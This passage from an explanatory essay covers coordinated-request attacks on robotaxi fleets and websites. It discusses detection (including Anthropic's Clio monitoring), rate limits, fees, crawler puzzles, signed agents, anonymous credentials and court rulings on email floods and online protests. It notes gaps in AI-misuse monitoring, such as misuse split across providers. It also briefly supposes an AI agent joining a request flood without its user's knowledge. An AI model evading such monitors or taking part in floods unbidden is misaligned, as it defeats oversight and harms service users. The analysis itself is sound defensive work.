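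Real crowds would suffer most from false alarms, because they produce the strongest signals of coordination when people most need the service. A passenger wrongly refused a ride after a concert may have a long walk home, and the consequences could be much worse in an evacuation. In Australia, a surge of people seeking help after losing their jobs or income set off the myGov portal's attack alarms.

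Human review avoids some of these mistakes, but takes time. Anthropic can investigate a group of suspicious accounts over days, because their conversations may continue for weeks. A fleet that receives 50 bookings for one street may have only minutes before the cars arrive, so its immediate response has to be something an honest crowd can tolerate, such as a short delay or a limit on cars in the area. Facebook was cautious even with SynchroTrap's high precision. It gave flagged accounts a test to pass and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the group's, so owners of hijacked accounts could keep their legitimate activity.

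### The cost to privacy

Detecting a group requires information about everyone who might belong to it, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A ride company that looks for accounts travelling to the same place at the same time will find pranksters, but also people going to a religious service or a protest. Shared payment cards and devices can reveal who lives or works together. If the company keeps these records longer, it can better distinguish coordinated requests from coincidence, but it also learns more about its customers' lives.

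Clio shows the trade-off between protecting privacy and finding coordinated accounts. In ordinary research runs, it tells the model to leave out private details, discards clusters that involve too few accounts, and has a model check the cluster summaries for anything private that remains. In safety runs, Anthropic omits the minimum size and the final check, and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Staff need to identify accounts to remove them, and a minimum size could hide a small operation. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff.

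Anthropic excludes some accounts from Clio, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. This protects confidential work, but it also means that Anthropic cannot use Clio to find patterns in those accounts.

An AI company's monitoring also doesn't cover requests sent to other companies. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may miss misuse split across different models. AI companies could detect some of this misuse by comparing their records, as Reserve found the false bookings in Chicago by comparing bookings across 45 restaurants. Reserve already held all those bookings, but competing AI companies would have to share information about their users' accounts or conversations, and most of it would concern people with no part in an attack.

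## Rate limits, fees and admission rules

A service can limit the damage from coordinated requests without knowing why people sent them. It can cap how many requests it accepts, charge for them, or choose which to serve first, and apply the same rule to pranksters and concertgoers. Because the service doesn't accuse anyone of abuse, an honest person affected by the rule usually loses some time or a few dollars rather than their account.

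### The token bucket

The usual way to limit requests is an algorithm called a token bucket. The tokens here are permits, unrelated to the pieces of words that AI providers charge for. Each account has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and gains r new ones a minute until it is full. Every request spends one token, and when the bucket is empty the service delays or refuses further requests. In t minutes, one account can therefore send at most

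b + r × t

requests. With b = 10 and r = 2, a customer can send ten requests at once and then two a minute, or 130 in the first hour. The capacity b allows for bursts, which are normal, while the refill rate r limits the long-run average.

If a rate limit allows each account b requests at once and r more per hour, N accounts can send N × (b + r × t) requests in t hours. With b = 10 and r = 120, a thousand accounts can send 10,000 requests at once and 130,000 in an hour. Tightening the limit hurts honest customers more than it hurts someone who can open new accounts. If the service cuts b and r to a tenth, someone with ten times as many accounts can send as many requests as before, but each honest customer can make only one request every five minutes.

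Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) concludes that rate limits only make sense if they depend on something scarce that an attacker cannot easily copy. An email address is slightly scarce, and a paid subscription more so. Kerb space is scarce in a different way, because an attacker cannot add more of it by creating accounts.

### What to limit

A service can give a bucket or a cap to anything it can count.

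| What the limit applies to | What it stops | What it lets through | Honest people it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per account | One account sending thousands | Many accounts sending a few each | Heavy users |
| Requests per place or resource | A pile-up at one kerb | Requests spread across a city | Real crowds |
| Cost of the work | A few very expensive requests | Many accounts, each within its budget | People with large jobs |
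| Jobs in progress | One account holding many cars | Many accounts with one job each | Anyone booking for a group |

Limits by cost suit AI services because requests vary widely in cost. If a short question costs 3.5 cents and a long coding request costs $1.25, a limit of 100 requests a day allows from $3.50 to $125 of work. A limit of $5 a day allows 142 short questions or four coding requests. The provider does not know the cost of a request until the model has finished writing, so it has to reserve an estimate and correct it afterwards.

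A limit on jobs in progress needs no estimate. If an account may have k jobs open at once and each takes T minutes, it cannot average more than k / T jobs a minute. For example, an account allowed one ride at a time can make only three 20-minute trips an hour. The permitted rate also falls automatically when a service is overloaded, since jobs then take longer. But the limit applies to each account separately, so it did not protect Lei and Ukkusuri's simulated ride platform.

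Websites often limit requests by internet address, although many people can share one. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, gives the example of a site that allows each visitor ten requests a second. If the site guesses that an address belongs to a virtual private network (VPN), which carries many people's traffic, it might allow that address 100. A wrong guess can give a single visitor the higher limit or hold everyone on a VPN to the lower one.

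### Five cars to one kerb

If fifty people each use their own account to order a car to the same dead-end street, as in the San Francisco prank, a limit of one booking per account blocks none of them. A limit of five cars heading to the same kerb at a time holds 45 of the orders in a queue. If nobody gets into the cars, five have wasted a trip instead of fifty, and the street stays clear.

Suppose fifty real parties come out of a small concert hall on that street, and each car takes five minutes to arrive and one minute to load. Under the cap, five cars leave every six minutes, so the last party leaves after an hour. The kerb stands empty for five of every six minutes while the next five cars are on their way. If the kerb has room for five cars, it can load five a minute, so without the cap and with perfect timing, the last party would leave after 15 minutes.

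The company can recover much of that time by holding cars in a car park one minute away and sending each one to the kerb only when a space is free. Each space then serves a party every two minutes instead of every six, and the last party leaves after about 25 minutes. But the company must commit more cars before it knows whether anybody will board.

It can reduce that risk by starting with a cap of five cars and raising it as cars leave with passengers. The cap would soon rise for a concert crowd but stay at five for a group that never boards. Pranksters could keep the cars coming by getting in and paying, but the fleet would then earn fares from them.

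A queue also helps because a waiting order does not yet hold a car. The app can show the expected wait and ask for confirmation before it assigns a car, so people who have found another way home drop out. Spreading passengers over several kerbs shortens the queue further, but some people find a two-block walk harder than others do, so the nearest spaces may need to be kept for them.

Waymo has not published its own cap. It has told riders on its help pages that a car waits up to five minutes unless it has to move on a busy road to avoid blocking traffic.

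### What a no-show costs

By Riley Walz's account, the San Francisco pranksters paid $5 for each car, and the cars waited about ten minutes. That is about $0.50 per vehicle-minute, assuming Waymo charged only for cars that came. If all fifty came, the total was $250 for about 500 vehicle-minutes. If the cars left after the five-minute wait given in Waymo's help pages, the rate was $1 per vehicle-minute.

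Figures published that spring give a rough estimate of what a car earns. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) reported more than 250,000 paid trips a week, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Scaling Up With US Manufacturing, Uber* (2025) put the fleet at 1,500 vehicles. That is about 24 trips per vehicle per day. Waymo's average quoted fare in San Francisco was $20.43, according to CleanTechnica's report of data from Obi, a price-comparison app. At that fare, a car took in about $490 a day, or $0.34 a minute averaged over 24 hours.

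Trips per car seem to have changed little since. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Together, these figures again give about 24 rides per car per day.

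By this measure the fee more than covers the lost income, but the daily average includes quiet nights and time spent charging. In a busy hour, a car that drives five minutes to a passenger and carries them for 15 earns $20.43 in those 20 minutes. A false booking can occupy the car for just as long if it drives five minutes each way and waits ten minutes for a passenger who never appears. Waits for Waymo, Uber and Lyft averaged about three to six minutes in late 2025, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* (Molla).

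| | Dollars per minute |
|---|---|
| No-show fee, counting only the ten-minute wait | 0.50 |
| No-show fee, counting five minutes' travel each way | 0.25 |
| Car's average takings, day and night | 0.34 |
| Car's takings on one ride after another | 1.02 |

So in a busy hour, the fee recovers about a quarter of what the car could have earned. To break even, the company would need to charge about $20, the price of an average ride, and that still leaves out the longer pick-ups that other passengers face when cars are scarce.

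When cars are plentiful, a false booking displaces no ride and costs the company little beyond electricity and wear. Cars may often be plentiful. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Empty driving also uses some staff time. Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, so a false booking that adds four empty miles would need help about one time in fifty.

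### Fees, deposits and surge pricing

A no-show fee costs false bookers far more per booking than it costs honest riders. If an honest rider misses one ride in 50, a $20 fee costs that rider an average of 40 cents per booking, while someone who never boards pays the full $20 every time. The $20 fee is above the $15 per false reservation that the Berkeley researchers thought would protect New York from a commercial rival. But it would have cost the San Francisco group only $1,000 in total, which some pranksters would pay to pull off a prank.

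The average also doesn't show who misses rides. People who walk slowly, have unreliable phones or cannot leave work on time will pay more often, and $20 matters much more to someone with $30 left until payday than to a software engineer. Uber's *Fees and surcharges explained* describes a per-minute charge for keeping a driver waiting. Uber waives this charge for certain riders, as its accessibility page explains. Membership schemes can instead leave more of the burden on people who cannot afford to join. Under Waymo's terms, members of Waymo Premier can have up to five cancellation charges waived each month.

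A company can make a fee fairer by matching it to the time a booking wasted. Uber's *Am I charged for canceling?* explains that some cancellation fees depend on how far the driver had gone and how long the journey took. Under these fees, a rider who cancels after 20 seconds pays less than one who lets a car cross the city first.

Fees that rise with each missed ride penalize honest people less. The first missed ride might be free, the second $5 and the third $20. These fees would have become expensive for the Uber recruiter who, by Lyft's count, cancelled 300 rides in two weeks from one account. The San Francisco group would have paid nothing, because each person missed only one ride.

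A deposit removes the risk that the company cannot collect the fee afterwards. The company takes $20 with the booking and returns it when the passenger boards. An honest rider gets the deposit back but needs to have the money when booking. Someone with $25 in the bank could afford a $12 ride but not the $20 deposit as well, and a bank may take days to release the hold. Asking for a deposit only when cars are scarce spares most riders this problem, but still burdens people trying to get home from a crowded place.

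Castillo and colleagues showed that surge pricing helps a fleet avoid long, wasteful pick-ups in a shortage, but in an attack it charges the wrong people. Waymo's *Trip pricing* lists demand and availability around the pick-up and drop-off points among the things that affect a fare. People who never board pay a no-show fee instead of the fare, so they avoid the increase that their bookings can cause for neighbours who want to travel. A company could apply the increase to them too by setting the no-show fee as a share of the quoted fare.

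Surge pricing gives scarce cars to the people most willing and able to pay, whereas a queue gives them to people who can wait. A nurse late for a shift may prefer the higher fare, and a student with time but little money may prefer the queue. Offering both lets each rider choose, provided the company reserves enough cars for the queue.

### Sharing an overloaded service

Fair queueing keeps one sender from crowding out the rest. The service gives each customer a separate queue and takes one request from each in turn. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute. In one minute, nine honest customers send ten each, and a tenth account sends 910. If the server picks at random from the 1,000 requests, about nine of the honest customers' 90 requests get through. With fair queueing, the server handles ten requests from each account, so all 90 honest requests get through.

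The benefit disappears if the tenth customer spreads the 910 requests over 91 accounts. There are now 100 queues, each getting one request through per minute, so the nine honest customers again get only nine through in total. To keep the benefit, the service has to assign queues by something harder to multiply than accounts. A ride company could give each neighbourhood its own queue, so that fifty bookings on one street compete mostly with each other. This would spare people across town the delay, though people on that street would still wait.

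Load shedding means refusing some requests so that a service can complete the others. Cloudflare describes a server that can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200. The server can drop half of them at random. Cloudflare says this may be unfair but is the only choice when a site has no other information about the senders.

Random dropping does the most harm to tasks with several steps. If buying a ticket takes five requests and the server drops half of all requests at random, only one buyer in 32 completes the purchase without retrying. The site would do better to refuse half the buyers at the start and let the others finish. The people it turns away would also learn sooner to come back later.

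The service can instead rank customers by priority and refuse the lowest-ranked first. Preferring customers with a history of completed rides would protect regular users from new false accounts, but visitors and new customers would go last. A service can also sell priority. Waymo Premier members get a higher place in the queue than non-members who request a trip at the same time and place, so non-members wait longer when cars run short.

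Suspending service in an area, which amounts to a cap of zero, is the least selective form of load shedding. Everyone there loses service, including people who had nothing to do with the attack. A company can limit the harm by closing the smallest area that clears the street and soon testing whether it can reopen. For example, it could send one car after 15 minutes and reopen gradually if the passenger boards. According to Walz, the closure in San Francisco lasted until morning.

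Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that if an online service blocks an AI agent platform because an attack came from it, the service also blocks every honest customer using that platform's agents, for example to order a pizza.

### Payment in computation

A website can also send each visitor's computer a puzzle to solve, and set aside resources for the visitor only after verifying the answer. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes these *client puzzles* as problems that take much more work to solve than to check.

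A typical puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The visitor's computer must find an input whose hash starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the answer with one calculation, whatever the value of k.

Anubis, a gate that many sites use against AI crawlers, sets puzzles of this kind, a method known as proof of work. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that Anubis's official documentation acknowledges the method's limits, and that proof of work should therefore complement stronger checks, such as recognising a browser by its technical traits.

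The puzzle would add little to the costs of a large crawler run by a company that spends millions on training data. In *NGCaptcha* (2025), a browser typically solved the puzzle in one to two seconds. At 1.5 seconds each, a million pages would take about 417 hours of computing. Assuming an hour on one processor core costs 5 cents, the bill would be $21. At half a second per puzzle, which *NGCaptcha* argues is still a considerable burden for a large campaign, the bill would be only $7 per million pages.

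The GNOME project's puzzle stopped nearly all requests to its code site, probably because most of the crawlers did not run the puzzle's script. The protection may therefore last only until the crawlers' operators decide that the site is worth running the script for. The puzzle also makes people with old phones wait longer and use more battery than people with new ones.

Some designs also set a mental task. *NGCaptcha* shows a picture test only after the browser has solved a computing puzzle, and relies on AI models' difficulty with optical illusions. This protection may already be out of date, because Mozilla reports that bots now solve picture tests and similar challenges faster and more reliably than people do. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) says such tests should not discriminate against disabled people and should offer versions for different senses.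 *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) instead gives the puzzles to the agents, so that each visit uses some of an AI model's time.

Computational puzzles suit requests that cost little to serve and do harm only in bulk. They would do little to protect a ride fleet, because a false booking can take $20 worth of a car's time, while a puzzle that a customer's phone could solve in a few seconds would cost an attacker at most a fraction of a cent.

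### Making accounts expensive

Limits per account work better if accounts are hard to obtain. If an account costs c dollars to create and sends m requests before the service closes it, it adds c / m dollars to the attacker's cost per request. A $10 account adds one cent per request if the service closes it after 1,000 requests, and $1 if the service closes it after ten. Identity checks raise c and detection lowers m, so each makes the other more effective, but neither adds any cost for fifty friends who already have accounts.

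A service can require a phone number, a payment card or a passport. These are harder to obtain in bulk than email addresses, but each requirement excludes some people, such as visitors without a local number or adults without a bank account. The service also has to keep records that link people's identities to what they did.

Cloudflare's "rate limit trilemma" says that a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, where no single authority decides who takes part; anonymity; and accountability, where a person who abuses the system faces consequences. The open web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so someone whose account is blocked can open another.

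### Signed agents

An AI platform can identify its own agents without identifying their users. It publishes a cryptographic key on the web, and each of its agents signs its requests with a matching secret key. A website uses the published key to check that the signature was made with the secret one. Cloudflare says that it, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business sign requests from their platforms this way. The specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), was still a working draft in September at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

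A website can use a valid signature to identify the platform that sent a request. It can then set a separate limit for that platform or complain to it about a sudden surge. But the website cannot tell whether 10,000 requests came from 10,000 customers or from one, and Cloudflare opposes using the signatures to identify individual users because of the risk to their privacy. The platform knows its own customers, so it has to set a limit for each of them.

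Signatures also make it easier for a site to favour some companies' agents over others. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) therefore proposes a system in which a site learns only that a trusted organisation has approved the agent. That organisation might, for instance, check that the agent's operator is a registered company or charge the operator $100.

### Credentials that carry a limit

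An anonymous credential lets people prove something about themselves, such as that they are still within a rate limit, without revealing who they are. The cryptographer David Chaum had the idea in the 1980s, long before the web, as Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) recounts. The simplest version in wide use, Privacy Pass, works like a book of tickets:

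1. The user's device picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the user has tickets left to claim, say 100 an hour, and signs the disguised number without seeing what it is.
3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The device shows the number and signature to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used that number before.

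The issuer never saw the ticket's number, so even if it and the website compare records, they cannot tell from the ticket alone who used it. But a website that detects abuse cannot cancel the user's remaining tickets.

Two newer designs address different weaknesses. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer does its work once, and the device can then make up to a fixed number of requests, including several at a time. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) holds a hidden balance. The agent proves that the balance is large enough without revealing it, and the website deducts a charge and returns an updated credential. The charge can depend on how much work the request caused, so an ACT can limit the total work an agent causes as well as the number of requests it makes. A website can cut off an abusive agent by not returning the credential. The agent has to wait for the updated credential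 before making another request, so an ACT allows only one request at a time. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger) lists this as a reason to use the design.

These features take computing power. Based on Cloudflare's published timings, a server needs about 0.16 seconds to issue and check enough credentials for 1,000 requests with the faster kind of single-use ticket, 0.74 seconds with an ARC and 1.8 seconds with ACTs. That is negligible compared with running an AI model, but noticeable for a site that serves simple pages.

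Anonymity also makes coordination harder to detect. The systems that found groups of false accounts at Facebook and Anthropic compared accounts with each other over time, which a website cannot do if it cannot connect two visits by the same agent. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that patterns of misuse become harder to detect, and that one bot can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap. A site that relies on anonymous credentials therefore has to assume they are expensive enough to deter this, because it has given up much of its ability to detect it.

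The most ambitious proposal is PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Any website that knows its users could vouch for them, for example because they pay for a subscription. The user's browser would exchange that endorsement for a credential at another site, which would learn only that one of the organisations it trusts had vouched for the visitor. An AI agent could carry its user's credential, so starting a hundred agents would not give a person a hundred allowances.

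If an endorsement hides its source, the site must give all newcomers the same initial allowance. Mozilla concludes that the site has to set that allowance for the least reliable organisation on its list. If one trusted organisation charges $10 for a subscription and another gives out free accounts, an attacker will use the free accounts. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show a site how much abuse comes through each organisation without exposing individual users.

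| Method | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed agent traffic | In use by several large platforms; specification still a draft |
| Privacy Pass | In use; billions of tokens a day at Cloudflare, mostly for privacy relay services |
| ARC and ACT | Drafts, with working demonstration code for ACT |
| PACT | A design whose details and security analysis are unfinished |

### Who is shut out

Most exclusion today comes from cruder methods. Cloudflare says that people who use a VPN are more likely to be blocked and that people on phones have particular trouble with picture tests. Mozilla says that websites that cannot tell a customer's agent from an abusive one are choosing to block both.

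Whom a credential could exclude depends on what people need to get one. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, rely on hardware that proves a device is running approved software. Mozilla objects that if such tokens spread, access to the web would depend on owning expensive devices from a few manufacturers. Google abandoned a similar plan, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Cloudflare warns that anonymous credentials could also restrict access in this way if sites demanded proof of a recent device or of an Apple or Google account. It proposes stopping work on them if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that counts.

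PACT is meant to avoid this by accepting many kinds of endorsement. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts that people would then farm tokens in bulk, and that the remedy would be the hardware checks PACT was supposed to replace. Under Mozilla's design, a person with no endorsement could still use a site by solving a puzzle or opening an account, as now. But once most visitors arrive with credentials, the site will have less reason to keep those options easy to use.

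## When the law treats a coordinated crowd as an attack

A court has to decide who did wrong, which rate limits and fees do not require. The obvious defence for the organiser of a coordinated-request attack is that a service that permits each request must permit all of them. Courts in England, the United States and Germany have each considered a version of this argument and reached different results, partly because the laws they applied protect different things.

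### Half a million emails

David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic and General dismissed him after three months' work. On 30 January 2004 he started a program that would send the company emails until somebody stopped it. Most of them appeared to come from its human resources manager. The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006) gives figures of half a million emails sent and about five million received. Each email listed other employees to be copied in, which may explain the difference. Lennon said after his arrest that he had wanted to cause a "bit of a mess up".

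The Computer Misuse Act 1990 made it a crime to modify a computer's contents with intent to impair its operation, knowing that the modification was unauthorised. An email adds data to the server that receives it, so Lennon's lawyer accepted that Lennon had modified the company's computers, but argued that the company had authorised this by running a server to receive emails. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case. SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks and Computer Misuse* (2006) summarises the reasoning as being that email could not work unless each message was authorised, and that authorisation did not end at any particular number of messages.

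The High Court overturned that decision in May 2006. Mr Justice Jack accepted that people who run email servers impliedly consent to receive emails, much as householders consent to visitors walking up the path. But a householder does not consent to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". The company's consent likewise covered emails meant to communicate with it, but not emails meant to disrupt its system. The judge suggested that if Lennon had asked first, the manager would have readily agreed to one email about Lennon's dismissal, but not to half a million.

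This also meant the court didn't need to set a cut-off point. Jack held that the court should consider Lennon's conduct as a whole, not email by email. Lennon had the same purpose throughout and sent all the emails by starting one program, so even the first was unauthorised.

Lord Justice Keene agreed, but put more weight on volume. He thought an owner may have consented to emails that are merely unwanted, but not to a quantity and speed likely to overwhelm the server. The two approaches could lead to different results if a faulty program flooded a server by accident. Because the program has no hostile purpose, Jack's reasoning might leave the owner's consent in place, while Keene's would not. Even under Keene's reasoning, the program's operator would lack the intent and knowledge that the offence required.

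Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew with an electronic tag, according to The Register's *Teen hacked e-mail server* (2006).

### A union's calls and emails

In September 2009 the American home builder Pulte Homes dismissed a construction worker. The Laborers' International Union said he was dismissed for wearing a union T-shirt, while Pulte cited misconduct and poor performance. The union asked its members to call and email the company, and hired an automatic dialling service. Pulte said thousands of messages clogged its voicemail, kept customers from reaching its sales offices and filled inboxes until staff could not do their work.

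Pulte sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, claiming that the union had accessed Pulte's computers without authorisation and had intentionally caused damage by what it sent. In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union, et al* (2011), the Sixth Circuit rejected the access claim and allowed the damage claim to proceed.

The access claim failed because anybody could call or email Pulte without a password, and Pulte did not allege that one call, or several, would have been unauthorised. The damage claim survived because the Act defines damage to include any impairment to the availability of data or a system, and the messages had allegedly left Pulte less able to use its phones and email. The union could be liable without knowing exactly what would fail, as long as it acted with the conscious purpose of causing damage. The court found enough signs of that purpose in the complaint,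 including the automatic dialling, the focus on three executives and the union's call to "fight back".

Under the American approach, permission to contact a company does not include permission to damage its systems, so courts need not decide when permission to call ran out. But this approach requires actual damage, whereas under Jack's reasoning a hostile flood is unauthorised even if the server keeps working normally.

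The Sixth Circuit was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed Pulte's allegations were true and did not find that the union had broken the law. It also refused to order the union to stop, because American law restricts such orders in labour disputes and requires a company to make every reasonable effort to negotiate first. Pulte had sent a demand on a Sunday and sued less than 48 hours later.

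### The online demonstration against Lufthansa

On 20 June 2001, two German groups, Libertad and Kein Mensch ist illegal ("No one is illegal"), held an online demonstration against Lufthansa because the airline carried people being deported from Germany. They scheduled it from ten until noon to coincide with the chief executive's speech to shareholders in Cologne. The organisers published a program that loaded Lufthansa's pages repeatedly. They announced the protest in advance, and somebody tried to register it with the city, which replied that it had no procedure for online demonstrations.

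Amtsgericht Frankfurt am Main's trial judgment, *„Online-Demo“ Urteil vom 01.07.2005* (2005), records about 1,262,000 requests from 13,614 internet addresses, or roughly 175 a second. Depending on their network, visitors waited three to ten minutes for a page or could not load it at all. Lufthansa's costs came to almost €48,000, including extra capacity it bought beforehand. However, Heise's *Higher Regional Court says online demonstration is not force* (2006) reported that it was still unclear how long the site had been slow or whether it had ever gone offline.

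The court fined Andreas-Thomas Vogel, who had called for the protest on his websites, €900 for publicly inciting coercion. Under German law, coercion requires force or a threat of serious harm. The court ruled that the electrical signals set off by the protesters' mouse clicks counted as force, and noted that a click takes about as much effort as pulling a trigger. It also compared the protest to blocking a letter box, and Jack made almost the same comparison ten months later.

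The appeal court overturned the conviction on 22 May 2006, eleven days after the High Court's decision in London. According to *Internet Demonstration Does Not Constitute Violence* (Fuchs, 2006), the court held that clicking a mouse exerted no physical force on anyone and that being unable to open a web page was not a physical harm. It also found no threat, because the protest had a fixed end and the organisers, who aimed to influence public opinion, had not made ending it conditional on Lufthansa giving up deportation flights.

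The Frankfurt appellate court found that the blockade was neither coercion nor the separate offence of suppressing data. EDRi's *Frankfurt Appellate Court says online demonstration is not coercion* concluded that the demonstration was therefore legal. The ruling did not establish a constitutional right to block websites, since Forum Recht's *Online-Demo doch nicht strafbar* points out that the court did not rule on constitutional protection for online protest.

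### Germany changes its law

Germany extended its computer-sabotage offence the following year. The new wording covers entering or transmitting data with intent to harm another person, if this significantly disrupts data processing that is important to somebody. In explaining the bill to the federal parliament, the government wrote that acts neutral in themselves could cause serious disruption, and gave denial of service as an example. Such acts closely resemble coordinated valid requests. The change took effect on 11 August 2007, according to the security consultant Christoph Wegener.

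The opposition party Die Linke objected that the offence would punish people for their attitude, because only the intent made the act criminal. It also claimed that the Frankfurt ruling had prompted the change. That claim is doubtful, because the justice ministry had presented a draft in the same month as the ruling, and Germany had to implement a European convention and an EU decision on computer crime.

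The committee report that contains these objections, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2007), also gives the majority's view that mass email protests would remain legal. The majority assumed that the senders would not intend harm and that freedom of expression would protect them. But the offence itself does not state this assumption, and the Pulte case shows how easily a company can attribute harmful intent to such a campaign.

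Prosecutors have used the offence against large groups. In 2012, they had 106 homes searched after an attack on the website of GEMA, a German music-rights organisation, according to Deitelhoff's *DDoS* (2012).

### Virtual sit-ins as protest

Virtual sit-ins began several years before the Lufthansa protest. Italian activists organised one in December 1995 against French nuclear tests. Supporters argue that protest has to follow business online. Vogel's appeal described the internet as where companies were building their largest branches, and Libertad's spokesman called it a real public space. Die Linke compared loading a page with sitting in a doorway. In both cases, it argued, people obstruct others just by getting there first, and Germany's constitutional court had ruled that mere presence in a sit-in was not a crime.

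Automation weakens the comparison. A person can sit in only one doorway and has to stay there, but one person can run a program on many machines and leave it sending requests. This objection applies fully to Lennon, who acted alone, but less clearly to the Lufthansa protest, where each address sent an average of 93 requests in two hours, or one every 78 seconds. A person could do that by hand, although the trial court found that the software could load pages faster than people can.

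A virtual sit-in can also silence someone, because a website often carries its owner's views. Die Linke noted that a former interior minister, Otto Schily, had considered blocking neo-Nazi websites in the same way. If the law allowed this for a cause that many people might support, it would be hard to refuse other causes, and a government could use the tactic against its critics.

The trial court was most persuasive about bystanders. Customers who wanted to book a flight had no responsibility for deportations. A march also delays people, but usually as a side effect, whereas the Lufthansa protesters intended to obstruct. Visitors to the site saw only a slow or missing page, so they did not learn there was a protest.

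The court was less convincing when it denied that the protest was an assembly. It reasoned that the participants could not communicate with each other during the protest, and that if they counted as an assembly, so would people who all mailed protest cards to the same address. But the Lufthansa protesters had responded to a shared call and acted at the same time for the same cause, which seems closer to demonstrating than to mailing separate cards.

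Even if a virtual sit-in deserved the same treatment as a physical one, it would not always be legal. In *1 BvR 388/05*, Germany's constitutional court (the Bundesverfassungsgericht) allows more tolerance for obstruction when the people affected have some connection to the protest's subject. In *Verkehrsblockaden aus Protest gegen Klimawandel als Nötigung* (2024), the Bavarian court BayObLG held that blocking roads in a climate protest can be coercion and that courts must weigh the circumstances of each case.

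### The tests that recur

| | Lennon | Pulte Homes | Lufthansa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To disrupt a former employer | To disrupt a company in a labour dispute, by Pulte's account | To coerce (trial court); to influence opinion (appeal court) |
| Participants | One person using false names | Union members and an automatic dialler | Thousands of people using a program |
| Openness | Disguised | Public campaign | Announced in advance |
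| Duration | Until staff stopped it | At least six days | Two hours |
| Third parties | Little discussed | Customers who could not get through | Visitors who could not load the site |
| Result | Guilty plea | Damage claim could proceed | Acquittal |

Purpose mattered most in these cases. It determined the limits of the company's consent in Lennon's case, supported the damage claim in Pulte's, and was central to both Frankfurt rulings. A test based on purpose also protects flash crowds. The Australians who overwhelmed the myGov portal in 2020 would pass it because they wanted welfare payments, although they did more damage than many attackers do. Purpose is harder to prove against a careful attacker, who would neither admit what he had done, as Lennon did, nor publish his plans, as the Lufthansa organisers did.

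An attack can be unlawful even when the participants are real. Most of the people who contacted Pulte were presumably real union members or supporters, but the union still had to answer the damage claim. False names do not always make an attack unlawful. In Lennon's case, Jack thought the malicious use of the manager's name was a further reason to treat the emails as unauthorised, but suggested that a harmless joke under a false name might be different.

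The trial court counted the Lufthansa protesters' advance warning against them, reasoning that it allowed the pressure on the airline to take effect. This seems a poor rule, because it gives organisers a reason to keep quiet, and the warning also let Lufthansa prepare. The court gave more weight to proportion, finding two hours far too long for a symbolic protest and noting that the organisers could have relied on the street demonstration in Cologne. None of the courts set a number of requests at which a protest becomes an attack.

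### Ride fleets and agents

The closest precedent for an attack on a ride fleet may be an old German ruling against somebody who had blocked a taxi company's telephone. Lawyers told activists about the ruling before the Lufthansa protest. They expected at worst a fine of up to 2,000 marks (about €1,000) for causing a public nuisance.

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution or lawsuit over the San Francisco robotaxi prank, and more than a year after the prank, Hong mentioned none. The only known penalty is the $5 no-show fee. Waymo would surely have refused if the group had asked permission to order fifty cars that nobody intended to ride in, so the prank would fail Jack's test. But the pranksters tied up cars rather than overloading computer systems, as Lennon and the union allegedly did. It is unclear whether a computer-crime law would cover a shortage of vehicles when the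 booking software works normally.

A company can charge a fee or close an account under its terms of service without going to court. But breaking those terms is not necessarily the same as accessing a system without permission. The Sixth Circuit distinguished people who exceed their permission from people who have none. Litigation also has not settled whether false ride bookings are unlawful, since Uber's suit against Ola produced no public ruling on that point.

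The rulings offer little protection to a person who starts software that sends the requests. Jack treated starting the program as the act by which Lennon sent every email, and the Sixth Circuit counted the automatic dialler as evidence of the union's intent. A person who tells an AI agent to join a flood of requests would probably be in a similar position. It is much less clear who should be held responsible if a user asks for something ordinary and the agent joins in without the user's knowledge. The user would lack the intent that all three countries' offences require, and these rulings did not involve software that made such choices itself.

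### Rules for driverless fleets

Regulators have responded to overloaded robotaxi fleets by imposing duties on the companies. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders to clear driverless cars from an area. CDLLife, a trucking publication, adds that companies must give first responders access to manual controls, and that the DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet and where it operates.

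Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must also tell first responders how to remove its vehicles from the road.

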